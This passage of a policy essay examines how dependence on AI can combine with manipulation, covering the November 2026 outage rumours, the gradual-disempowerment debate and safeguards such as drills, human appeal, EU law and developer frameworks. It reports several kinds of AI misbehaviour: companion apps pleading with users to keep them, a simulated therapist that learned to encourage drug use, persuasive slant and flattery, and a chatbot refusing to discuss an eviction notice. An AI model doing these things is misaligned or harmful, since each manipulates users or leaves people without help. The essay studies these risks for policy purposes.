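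Suppose a town closes its benefits advice office because most claimants use the benefit agency's chatbot. The chatbot tells one claimant that the agency was right to stop her payment, and she no longer knows anyone who could check the decision. When the council proposes to reopen the office, she asks the chatbot about the proposal, and its answer is mostly about the cost.

### How strong each link is

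Researchers have tested parts of this loop, but no published study seems to have followed the same people through the whole loop. In the table, "shown" means studies have observed the effect in people or it follows from the definition of dependence. "Plausible" means related findings suggest it, and "conjectural" means it rests mostly on theory.

| Link | Closest evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a chatbot increases exposure to it | Someone with no other source of advice has to keep asking it | Shown, almost by definition |
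| Dependence increases trust | People monitor an automated system poorly when other tasks compete for their attention | Plausible |
| Weaker skills hide errors | Programmers who learned with an AI assistant fell furthest behind on questions about faults in code | Shown, in a small experiment |
| Weaker skills hide manipulation | People who hear a higher share of false claims are hardly more likely to feel that someone lied | Plausible |
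| Influence keeps people using a system | Companion apps that plead or tease at a goodbye hold people for up to 80 seconds longer | Shown for minutes, conjectural for years |
| Influence turns people against limits on AI | Chatbots can change people's views on other policies | Conjectural |

The loop also requires systems that both provide something essential and talk to people. A town can come to depend on a pharmacy's ordering software, but that software can't influence anyone through conversation. The risk is greater when one chatbot handles benefit claims and answers political questions, or when one company supplies both services.

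People can depend on a system without trusting it. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Institutions Must Lead Now in Building Up Human Resilience*, a collection of expert essays, the legal scholar Fernando Barrio expects many countries to adopt AI because nothing else is available at the necessary scale. Distrust would weaken the loop between dependence and manipulation, since wary people check what they can, but someone with no alternative may still have to act on an answer she doubts.

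The evidence is weakest for the political link. Some users who were attached to GPT-4o campaigned against its withdrawal, but nobody has shown that the model persuaded them to do so.

Even if every link is real, the loop may be weak. Suppose researchers could measure dependence, failure to notice manipulation, and reluctance to leave on a common scale, and each passed on half of any change to the next. A 10-point rise in dependence would then come back as

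10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 points

and all later rounds together would bring the total rise to only about 11.4 points. If each link passed on 90%, the total would be about 37 points. If they passed on more than 100%, dependence would keep growing until something else stopped it. Nobody has measured these strengths, so evidence that each link exists does not show that the loop runs out of control.

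### The rumours of November 2026

The outages of November 2026 made many people notice how much they relied on systems they could not check. Jake Smith, who makes political videos, described "a sense of helplessness" in the Los Angeles Times. Rumours of a much larger disaster spread at the same time, but they had started before the outages.

*Sociālajos tīklos izplatās biedējoši brīdinājumi par 17. novembri*, an article on the Latvian news site Jauns.lv, traces a rumour about 17 November to an anonymous X post of 31 October that cited a supposed source on the dark web. People added details as they reposted it. In one version, hackers would attack everything connected to the internet that day, bank balances would show zero, and the internet would stay off for three months while an advanced AI system repaired it.

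Some of the rumour's details came from real events. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had scheduled a routine national test of the emergency alert system for 17 November. Lead Stories' *Trump Did NOT Post on Truth Social Urging People to 'Stock Up'* (2026) explains that the Pentagon was considering whether major bases should be able to run independently for 90 days, and that Britain had begun encouraging households to keep three days' supplies. When Microsoft's email failed on 12 November and American flights stopped the next day, anyone who had heard the rumour could take both as confirmation. In Black Enterprise's *Americans Stockpile Emergency Supplies Amid Wave Of Tech Outages* (2026), Whitney Phillips, who studies information politics, says that uncertainty can lead people to connect unrelated events.

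The stockpiling also began before the outages, though they may have prolonged it. Lotz (2026), in *Doomsday prepping goes mainstream*, reports that sales at the retailer Survival Frog rose 450% between 27 October and 16 November, and that most of its recent buyers were new customers. According to Mint's *Doomsday fears, blackout rumours and tech outages*, Costco's American sales of rice, canned food, water, generators and batteries had been rising since late October.

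Sources disagree about whether this was panic buying. The Week quotes Bloomberg's description of a "panic-buying spree", but Nik Modi, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, called the purchases a "modest tailwind" for a few types of product. In The Straits Times' *‘Doomsday prepping’ spikes in US as tech outages drive shopper paranoia* (2026), he describes them as deliberate stockpiling that a cyberattack or another shock could turn into real panic buying within days.

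Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told lawmakers that the outages came from separate maintenance problems and technical changes. Senator Josh Hawley said that if so, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world". When Vice President JD Vance said that people did not need to stock up on food and water, an influencer known as the Queen of Doomsday told her followers to prepare. Vance had also said that "you have to be prepared for everything", and other governments were recommending emergency supplies, so people had reason to be unsure what to do.

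These reactions do not show how many people believed the rumours. In *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories* (Watford, 2026), the political scientist Joseph Uscinski warns against treating viral posts as evidence of a wider change in belief, because most conspiracy theories soon fade. Buying water is also a poor measure of belief, because a family may think a blackout unlikely and still want three days' supply.

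### Whether AI spread the rumours

There is little evidence that AI helped spread the rumours. Jauns.lv reports that influencers used AI-generated images and a scene from *The Simpsons* as supposed proof. Someone also altered a video of President Trump so that he appeared to announce a 90-day blackout, and the account that posted it was promoting cryptocurrency. *No evidence that a U.S. blackout is expected Nov. 17* (Briceño, 2026) calls the video manipulated but does not say that anyone used AI to make it.

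A fake post in Trump's name told people to store 90 days of supplies and withdraw their cash. It drew millions of views, according to Hindustan Times' *Viral social media post falsely claims Trump urged Americans to stock up*, but anyone could have written it without AI.

There is no documented case of a chatbot endorsing the blackout rumour or telling people to stockpile. Hindustan Times' *‘Blackout’ conspiracy theories spread amid planned emergency alert system test across US* (2026) quotes Grok's correct answer that no blackout was planned and the alert test was routine. The question was fairly easy, since FEMA had announced the test two months earlier. Other chatbots may have given worse answers in private conversations that nobody has reported.

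A separate operation that month shows that AI-made videos can reach a large audience without most commenters objecting. HeadTopics' *McGill report says deepfake network spreads false U.S.-Canada trade war content* describes nearly 300 accounts that made real influencers appear to say things they had not said. Their videos drew 22.1 million views in three months. Only 6.3% of commenters called a video inauthentic or propaganda, and one in ten addressed the narrator as a real person. Viewers who recognised a fake may have moved on without commenting, so these figures probably overstate how many people the videos fooled.

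### Crises need fewer believers

In a crisis, a rumour can do harm even if most people reject it. Suppose a town's shops hold two days' stock of food and each household normally buys one day's worth at a time. If a fifth of households each buy an extra ten days' worth on the same day, total demand is

1 + (0.2 × 10) = 3 days' worth

and the shelves are empty before closing time. People who never believed the rumour then have a good reason to buy whatever they can find. If the shops held two weeks' stock, they would still have 11 days' worth left.

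Dependence can therefore reduce the influence needed to cause harm. If better forecasts let shops hold less stock, a smaller group of frightened people can empty them. A bank can similarly run short of cash if many customers follow false advice to withdraw their money. Modi's description suggests that the November buying stayed far below the level that would empty shops. Buying spread over several weeks can even help, because it leaves households with supplies to fall back on.

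A chatbot can also mislead people early in a crisis, when it has few reliable reports to draw on. In June 2025, while Israel and Iran were exchanging missile strikes, users on X asked Grok about an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, analysed about 130,000 posts and found that Grok alternated between denying and confirming that the airport had been destroyed, sometimes within a minute. Different answers also gave the airport's location as Tehran, Beirut or Gaza.

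The study does not show that anyone came to harm, and the answers were errors with no sign of attempted manipulation. But a family deciding whether to drive to an airport might have received either answer. The contradiction would be a nuisance if they could also phone the airline or listen to local radio, but they would have nowhere to check if the airline had replaced its telephone staff with a chatbot that drew on the same posts.

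### The case for gradual disempowerment

A society could also lose control of its institutions without a crisis. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that this could happen even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Their argument has roughly six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well at present, though far from perfectly.
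2. They do so partly because people steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people's labour, thought and cooperation.
3. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for much of this participation, and competition will push firms and governments to use it.
4. Institutions that need people less will have less reason to serve them, and AI may also weaken the influence of votes and purchases.
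5. Losses of influence spread between institutions. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can lobby governments and shape what people read.
6. People could therefore lose their influence permanently.

The argument depends most on the fourth step. A government that raises much of its money by taxing wages benefits from healthy, educated workers. If it raised most of its money from a few AI companies, schools would bring it less revenue, though voters might still insist on them. Governments also need officials and soldiers, who can refuse to carry out an order. Their ability to refuse gives the public real but unreliable protection. In the Dutch benefits scandal, officials treated innocent parents as fraudsters for years.

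Antoine Vergne, who organises public participation in government, cites a similar idea from Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine in his essay for the Imagining the Digital Future collection. They call it the "intelligence curse", by analogy with countries whose rulers can live on oil revenue and neglect their citizens. Vergne sees a danger that elites would need neither the consent nor the productivity of most people.

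The comparison also suggests how people might avoid the danger. Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy, in part because it had strong institutions before the oil arrived. Pensioners also complicate the argument, since they do little paid work but have great political influence in many countries. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and that no country has tried to preserve democracy when almost nobody's work was needed.

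Institutions could stop serving people even if those people understood what was happening, but manipulation would make this harder to reverse. Voters could demand changes if they noticed that public services no longer worked for them, unless the AI systems that supplied those services also persuaded them that nothing was wrong.

### Objections to the argument

Some critics doubt that people would lose control of AI systems that did what they were told, because people could own these systems, profit from them and use them as advisers. For example, a voter who found a new law too complicated could ask her own AI how it would affect her. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, has argued along these lines. The objection is serious, but it holds only if most people have an AI that serves them rather than its supplier, and training an AI for approval does not guarantee that.

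Others expect governments to tax AI companies and share the proceeds. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit replies that such answers move the problem from one institution to another. An economist may rely on the state to redistribute money, while a political scientist relies on an informed public to control the state. If AI weakens all of these institutions together, we can't assume that any of them will rescue the others. This is a fair warning against circular arguments, but it does not show that the institutions will all weaken together. Courts, voters and newspapers have long depended on each other, and a country can often recover when one of them fails.

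In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue mainly against predictions of superintelligence, but their account also conflicts with the third step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. The two expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take much longer to change than laboratories take to improve a model. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until owners had redesigned buildings and work around them, which took about 40 years.

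Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. For example, a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when researchers tested it in a hospital. Such failures give hospitals reason to be cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that as AI takes over more tasks, people will spend more of their work specifying, supervising and checking what it does.

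"AI as Normal Technology" lists slow harms such as inequality, concentrated power and the erosion of social trust among the risks that would matter most if its thesis is correct. The two sides therefore agree on many of the dangers and disagree mainly about how fast people will hand over control, whether institutions can correct their mistakes, and whether people can take control back.

### Speed, correction and reversibility

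The evidence on how fast AI is being adopted is mixed. British financial firms described few of their AI uses as fully autonomous in the 2024 survey, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. But individuals can adopt a chatbot in minutes, and hundreds of millions have done so. Slow adoption also protects less against deskilling than against sudden accidents, because if an office loses one experienced caseworker a year, nobody may notice until the last one leaves.

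Institutions have corrected automated mistakes, but at very different speeds. HMRC changed its child benefit checks within months, partly because claimants could phone and newspapers reported their stories. Australia took years to pause its unlawful cancellations of welfare payments and to settle with Robodebt's victims. A society that replaced its telephone staff and local reporters with AI would lose some of its ability to correct AI's mistakes.

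Sienicki and Sienicki describe this disagreement as a race between what AI systems can do and what institutions can do to monitor, restrict and interrupt them. If AI capabilities grow faster, the gap widens, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this does not prove control is inadequate, since existing safeguards may leave plenty of margin. A gap that stays the same may also be unsafe already. Neither capability has an agreed measure, so the race cannot yet be used for forecasting.

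Reversibility is the hardest of the three to judge. The Sienickis argue that disempowerment becomes permanent only when people lose every realistic way of regaining influence, and that this could happen while they are still alive and materially well off. The lock-in models explain how people might keep a system that no longer served them, but these models are still untested. Italian programmers recovered quickly from losing ChatGPT in 2023, but they had not used it for long.

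Kulveit and colleagues' argument concerns a society that has relied on AI for much longer than any existing society has. A benefit office or hospital can test whether it already depends on AI by trying to work without it for a day. Failing would show that it does, but getting through the day would not show that it could manage for a month.

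## Measures that keep fallbacks working and limit manipulation

A service depends on an AI system when the time it takes to notice a failure (D) plus the time it takes to get a substitute working (S) is longer than the time before serious harm occurs (H). Measures against dependence therefore have to shorten D or S, or lengthen H. For example, a benefit office that works without AI for a day tests its fallback and gives its staff some practice. Measures against manipulation can change the model, set rules for the company that releases it, or help the people who talk to it.

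### Scheduled work without AI

The most direct way to keep a skill is to use it. Park and colleagues simulated a rule that made people do a fixed share of their tasks without AI, assuming AI had 90% of human capability. On a scale where 1 is full skill, average skill settled at 0.16 without the rule, 0.31 when people did a fifth of their tasks unaided, and 0.53 when they did two fifths. Park and colleagues describe the one-fifth case as one AI-free day a week, a gain of 92% over having no rule, but it still leaves people with less than a third of full skill.

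Lambiotte's equations lead to a similar result. If someone works without AI for a share p of the time, the two equations combine into

ds/dt = pλ(1 − s) − (1 − p)λs = λ(p − s)

so skill settles at p, or 0.2 for one day a week. Both models probably exaggerate the loss for physical skills, since the airline pilots tested in 2014 could mostly still fly by hand with little practice.

Park and colleagues estimate that people produce about 20% less on days without AI, so one such day in a five-day week lowers weekly output by 4%. The loss is larger where AI saves more time. A nurse who approves 200 requests a day with AI and decides 60 without it would get through 860 in that week instead of 1,000. An employer can reduce the loss by having staff take turns practising without AI, or practise only the tasks where a lost skill would matter.

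Airlines have the most experience with practicing fallbacks. In safety notices cited by Park and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommends more manual flying when pilots' workload is low. US rules also require airlines to train pilots regularly in a simulator, where they fly by hand through problems such as unreliable airspeed readings. Accidents are too rare to show how many this practice prevents. Practice can also miss important skills. For example, flying by hand on a calm day does little to maintain the navigation skills that the pilots in the 2014 study had trouble with.

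### Drills that switch the system off

A drill tests equipment and procedures as well as skills. US government safety guides for electronic health records advise hospitals to hold an unannounced downtime drill at least once a year and keep enough paper forms to care for inpatients for eight hours. A hospital can limit the risk from a drill by switching off the records system on one ward at a time, though care on that ward will be slower that day.

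Many hospitals seem to need practice working without electronic records. *Implications of Electronic Health Record Downtime* (Larsen et al., 2018) examined 76 safety reports linked to downtime. In 46% of them, staff had not followed the downtime procedures or the hospital had none. The study cannot show how well hospitals with regular drills do, because outages that staff handle smoothly rarely produce a safety report.

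Short drills are also a poor test of readiness for long outages. After a cyberattack in October 2020, the University of Vermont Medical Center worked without its electronic records for nearly four weeks, far longer than eight hours' worth of paper forms would last.

A drill also doesn't teach staff to catch wrong answers, because everyone knows the system has stopped. Staff can practise this only if someone plants errors. Airports do something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to keep staff alert. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system with help from software that diagnosed faults. Students who had seen the software fail during training checked its advice more carefully, though some complacency remained.

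Planted errors can also make staff trust a system too little. Ahmed and colleagues describe research in which people rejected an accurate system after seeing it fail once. Trainers who plant errors therefore also need to tell staff how often the system is wrong.

### Manual routes and human appeal

A benefit office can keep a manual route open at low cost by using it for a random sample of cases. Suppose software decides 100,000 cases a month and gets 5% of them wrong. If caseworkers also decide 5,000 of those cases from scratch, without seeing the software's answer, the office needs about 31 caseworkers, each handling 160 cases a month. Their sample would include about 250 of the software's errors every month, which shortens D, and they would stay in practice on ordinary cases.

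If the software stopped, those 31 people could decide only the 5,000 most urgent cases. The office would need another rule for the rest, such as continuing existing payments until someone has reviewed them. Continuing payments lengthens H and takes little administrative work, but the office will sometimes pay people who no longer qualify.

Appeals also reveal errors, but only when people file them. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025), by the health research organisation KFF, reports that patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of refusals by private insurers that run plans for older Americans, and won at least partly in 81.7% of those appeals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this does not mean that four fifths of all refusals were wrong. But a system that relies on complaints will miss many mistakes, particularly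 those affecting people who are ill or short of time.

The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in many important decisions that organisations make solely by automated means. In theory, the rule might not apply if an employee approves each draft decision. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. The AI Act will require more detailed human oversight for uses such as deciding who is eligible for benefits, but EU lawmakers have postponed those requirements. Neither law helps much if the reviewer lacks the time or power to change the result.

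### Second suppliers and looser coupling

A hospital with two suppliers can still lose both to a shared failure, and the software that switches between them can also fail. If each supplier is down 1% of the time and a tenth of that downtime has a common cause, as in the earlier example, both are down together for about nine and a half hours a year. If the switching software is also down 1% of the time, the hospital loses service for about 97 hours a year, compared with 88 hours with one supplier and no switch. If the software is down only 0.2% of the time, the total falls to about 27 hours.

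A fallback that works differently from the main system usually shares fewer components with it. Fixed rules on a local computer or a paper form do not depend on a language model's data centre, and they will not repeat the model's mistakes about a rare disease. They are less capable, so the hospital has to accept a reduced service while it uses them.

Suppliers can prevent some common-cause failures by releasing changes in stages. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. If the company had first sent the update to 1% of them and waited, it could have limited the crashes to about 85,000 computers. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases. However, releasing a security fix in stages leaves most customers exposed for longer, which matters more if AI helps attackers find flaws quickly.

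Operators can also limit how far an AI system's faults spread. In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, the ACSC, published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (NSA, 2025). Operational technology is the equipment that controls physical processes, such as the valves in a water plant. The agencies recommend that plants send data out to an AI system without giving it lasting access to the control network. The AI can then advise an engineer to close a valve but cannot close it, so the plant responds somewhat more slowly.

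Rules that automatically halt a fast system can backfire. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped stock trading for the day once prices had fallen 7%. Traders seem to have rushed to sell before trading stopped, which pushed prices towards the limit. The rule closed the market twice in four days, and regulators suspended it. A bank that limits withdrawals to prevent a run during an AI failure could likewise start one.

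### What operators of essential services have to do

Voluntary guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners warns plant operators that staff may lose the manual skills they need when AI fails. It advises operators to teach staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or vibration. It also advises them to list their AI components and everything that relies on them, return to a non-AI system when performance falls below a set limit, and insist on being able to turn AI features off. The guidance states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants.

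In the agencies' hypothetical example, a company uses AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and hopes to cut downtime by a quarter. If the predictions get worse, a company that still follows its old maintenance schedule loses only the reduction in downtime, but without that schedule it may lose the generator. However, the guidance mainly recommends training and clear procedures to address skill loss, and no rule requires operators to try running a shift without AI.

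The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms in the EU to register their contracts with technology suppliers, assess whether they rely too heavily on a few, and keep tested plans for leaving suppliers that support critical functions. European supervisors can also inspect suppliers that they designate as critical, and can fine those that do not cooperate. Their first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, but no company whose main product is a language model. Supervisors can therefore learn more about the data centres that run a bank's chatbot than about the company that trained its model.

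DORA makes banks' dependence on the same suppliers visible but does not necessarily reduce it. Each bank may reasonably choose the most reliable cloud supplier, and all of them may choose the same one. An exit plan that works for one bank could fail if a hundred banks had to leave that supplier in the same week.

Another EU law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, covers services such as energy, drinking water, health and food. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify the organisations whose failure would seriously disrupt these services. Once notified, those organisations have ten months to take resilience measures, including plans for alternative supply chains, so many have until 2027 to finish. The directive is not specific to AI, but if an operator cannot deliver water without a particular AI model, that dependence is clearly a risk it should report.

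### What the EU ban on manipulation covers

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when the aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A parallel ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

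A chatbot that used false claims to talk a patient out of taking insulin would probably meet every condition in Article 5. A companion app that uses a teasing hint to keep a user for another 90 seconds would probably not meet the condition of significant harm. A slanted assistant that swayed one voter in 600 would be even harder to bring under Article 5, because the harm is to an election and nobody can identify the voters it swayed.

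Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback, even if nobody planned the manipulation. It would cover a system like Williams and colleagues' simulated therapist, which learned to encourage drug use in susceptible users, if a company released it.

The ban has applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, authorities have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, several EU governments missed the deadline to name those authorities, so at first nobody was responsible for enforcing the ban in some countries.

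The Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, addresses manipulation before models are released. Signatories must always assess their most powerful models for four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The manipulation risk is that a model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Like Article 5, the code defines manipulation mainly by harmful outcomes, as Akbulut and colleagues note.

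Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties on these models are binding, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The small model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained to persuade would fall far below that threshold. Article 5 would still apply to anyone who used it to manipulate people, but nobody would have had to test the model first.

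### Developers' own limits

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Under the current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen during people's interactions with the model and must be reasonably likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls the threshold exploratory.

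A lower alert threshold is meant to give warning before a model reaches the main threshold. If a model reaches the main one, Google must develop safeguards, test whether people can get around them, and prepare a safety case, which is a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body then decides whether to release the model.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that Gemini 3 Pro manipulated people more effectively than material made without generative AI, but not significantly more effectively than earlier models, and did not reach the alert threshold. The comparison with earlier models is only partly reassuring, because it would not reveal a risk that those models already posed.

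The threshold also leaves gaps. The framework treats manipulation as misuse, so it does not directly address a model that learns to flatter people because they approve of flattery. In deciding whether a release is acceptable, Google may also consider whether a rival's model is already as capable and has weaker safeguards. That makes sense for one release, since withholding it would prevent little harm, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

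OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the severe risks it tracks. An early version of its Preparedness Framework listed persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy, but persuasion is not among the three tracked categories in the April 2025 version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company instead handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

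Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue or leave it to its existing usage rules. Testing before release may be the wrong way to address persuasion, because the harm is gradual and depends on how people use a product. But OpenAI enforces usage rules by catching customers who break them, which would not catch a slant in ChatGPT itself. OpenAI has signed the EU code, so it still has to assess harmful manipulation in its most powerful models.

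Other developers still track the risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2025) lists persuasion and manipulation among seven critical risk areas. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began revising its framework again in August 2026, after a new model came close to the critical level for cyber risk. OpenAI's new monitoring of its own agents adds about 20% to computing costs. Monitoring hundreds of millions of ordinary conversations for manipulation could also be expensive, and it would raise privacy problems that monitoring agents does not.

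### Rules for companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. Operators must also have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

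California's law, in force since January 2026, requires similar crisis procedures and a notice that the chatbot is AI wherever a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. Operators must also suggest a break every three hours to users they know are minors and take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An early draft would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep users coming back, but legislators removed that part. Neither state specifically forbids chatbots from pleading with users who say goodbye.

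China has been more willing to regulate people's relationships with AI. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The government's December 2025 draft would have required companies to watch for signs of dependence, remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily. The last duty addresses the behaviour that De Freitas and colleagues found in five companion apps. But a company can detect dependence only by analysing users' most private conversations, and a government could demand access to the results.

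Older laws have sometimes produced penalties sooner. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million, partly because the company had no adequate way to keep minors out. The fine concerned data protection and age checks, so it did little to settle how attached a companion app is allowed to make its adult users.

### Do labels, training and friction work?

Many of these rules assume that people will be more careful if they know they are dealing with AI. Experiments give little support for this. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Some were told that an AI expert had written the message, some that a human expert had written it, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points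 on average. Nearly everyone believed the labels, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved. Chen and colleagues found the same for a chatbot that identified itself as AI.

AI labels stop companies from passing chatbots off as people and make it harder to fake majority support. But they seem to do little for someone who already knows she is talking to a machine. In *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026), Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that repeated reminders could even distress isolated users. They say researchers should test this possibility before lawmakers require more reminders.

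Teaching people to recognise manipulation has had small effects. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues, in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), showed YouTube users short videos about techniques such as emotional language and false choices. Soon afterwards, viewers were about 5 percentage points better at identifying such a technique. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed studies of games with the same aim and found that players had mostly become more suspicious of all news, including true news. Such training may also do little against chatbots that persuade mainly by making many factual claims.

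Design friction makes people stop and think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several forms of it with 199 participants, such as having them make their own decision before they saw the AI's suggestion. Participants followed wrong suggestions less often than when the AI only explained its suggestions. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, and participants liked them less, so a company that competes on user ratings has little reason to adopt them. A hospital that adds them to every decision may teach staff to click through them without thinking.

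Changing what a chatbot does has worked better than warning its users. This was the case when researchers limited GPT-4o to accurate information, and when the AI tutor in the Turkish school experiment gave hints instead of answers. But such changes can make a chatbot less useful to someone who needs a direct answer.

Protections of this kind can be hardest on people who already depend on AI. Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. The law protects patients from untested products, but people who cannot find or afford a therapist may lose the only help available to them at night. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses to discuss an eviction notice and recommends a lawyer instead gives safe advice to a tenant who can pay for one. A tenant who cannot, and whose local advice office has closed, must still reply within 14 days, without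 help.
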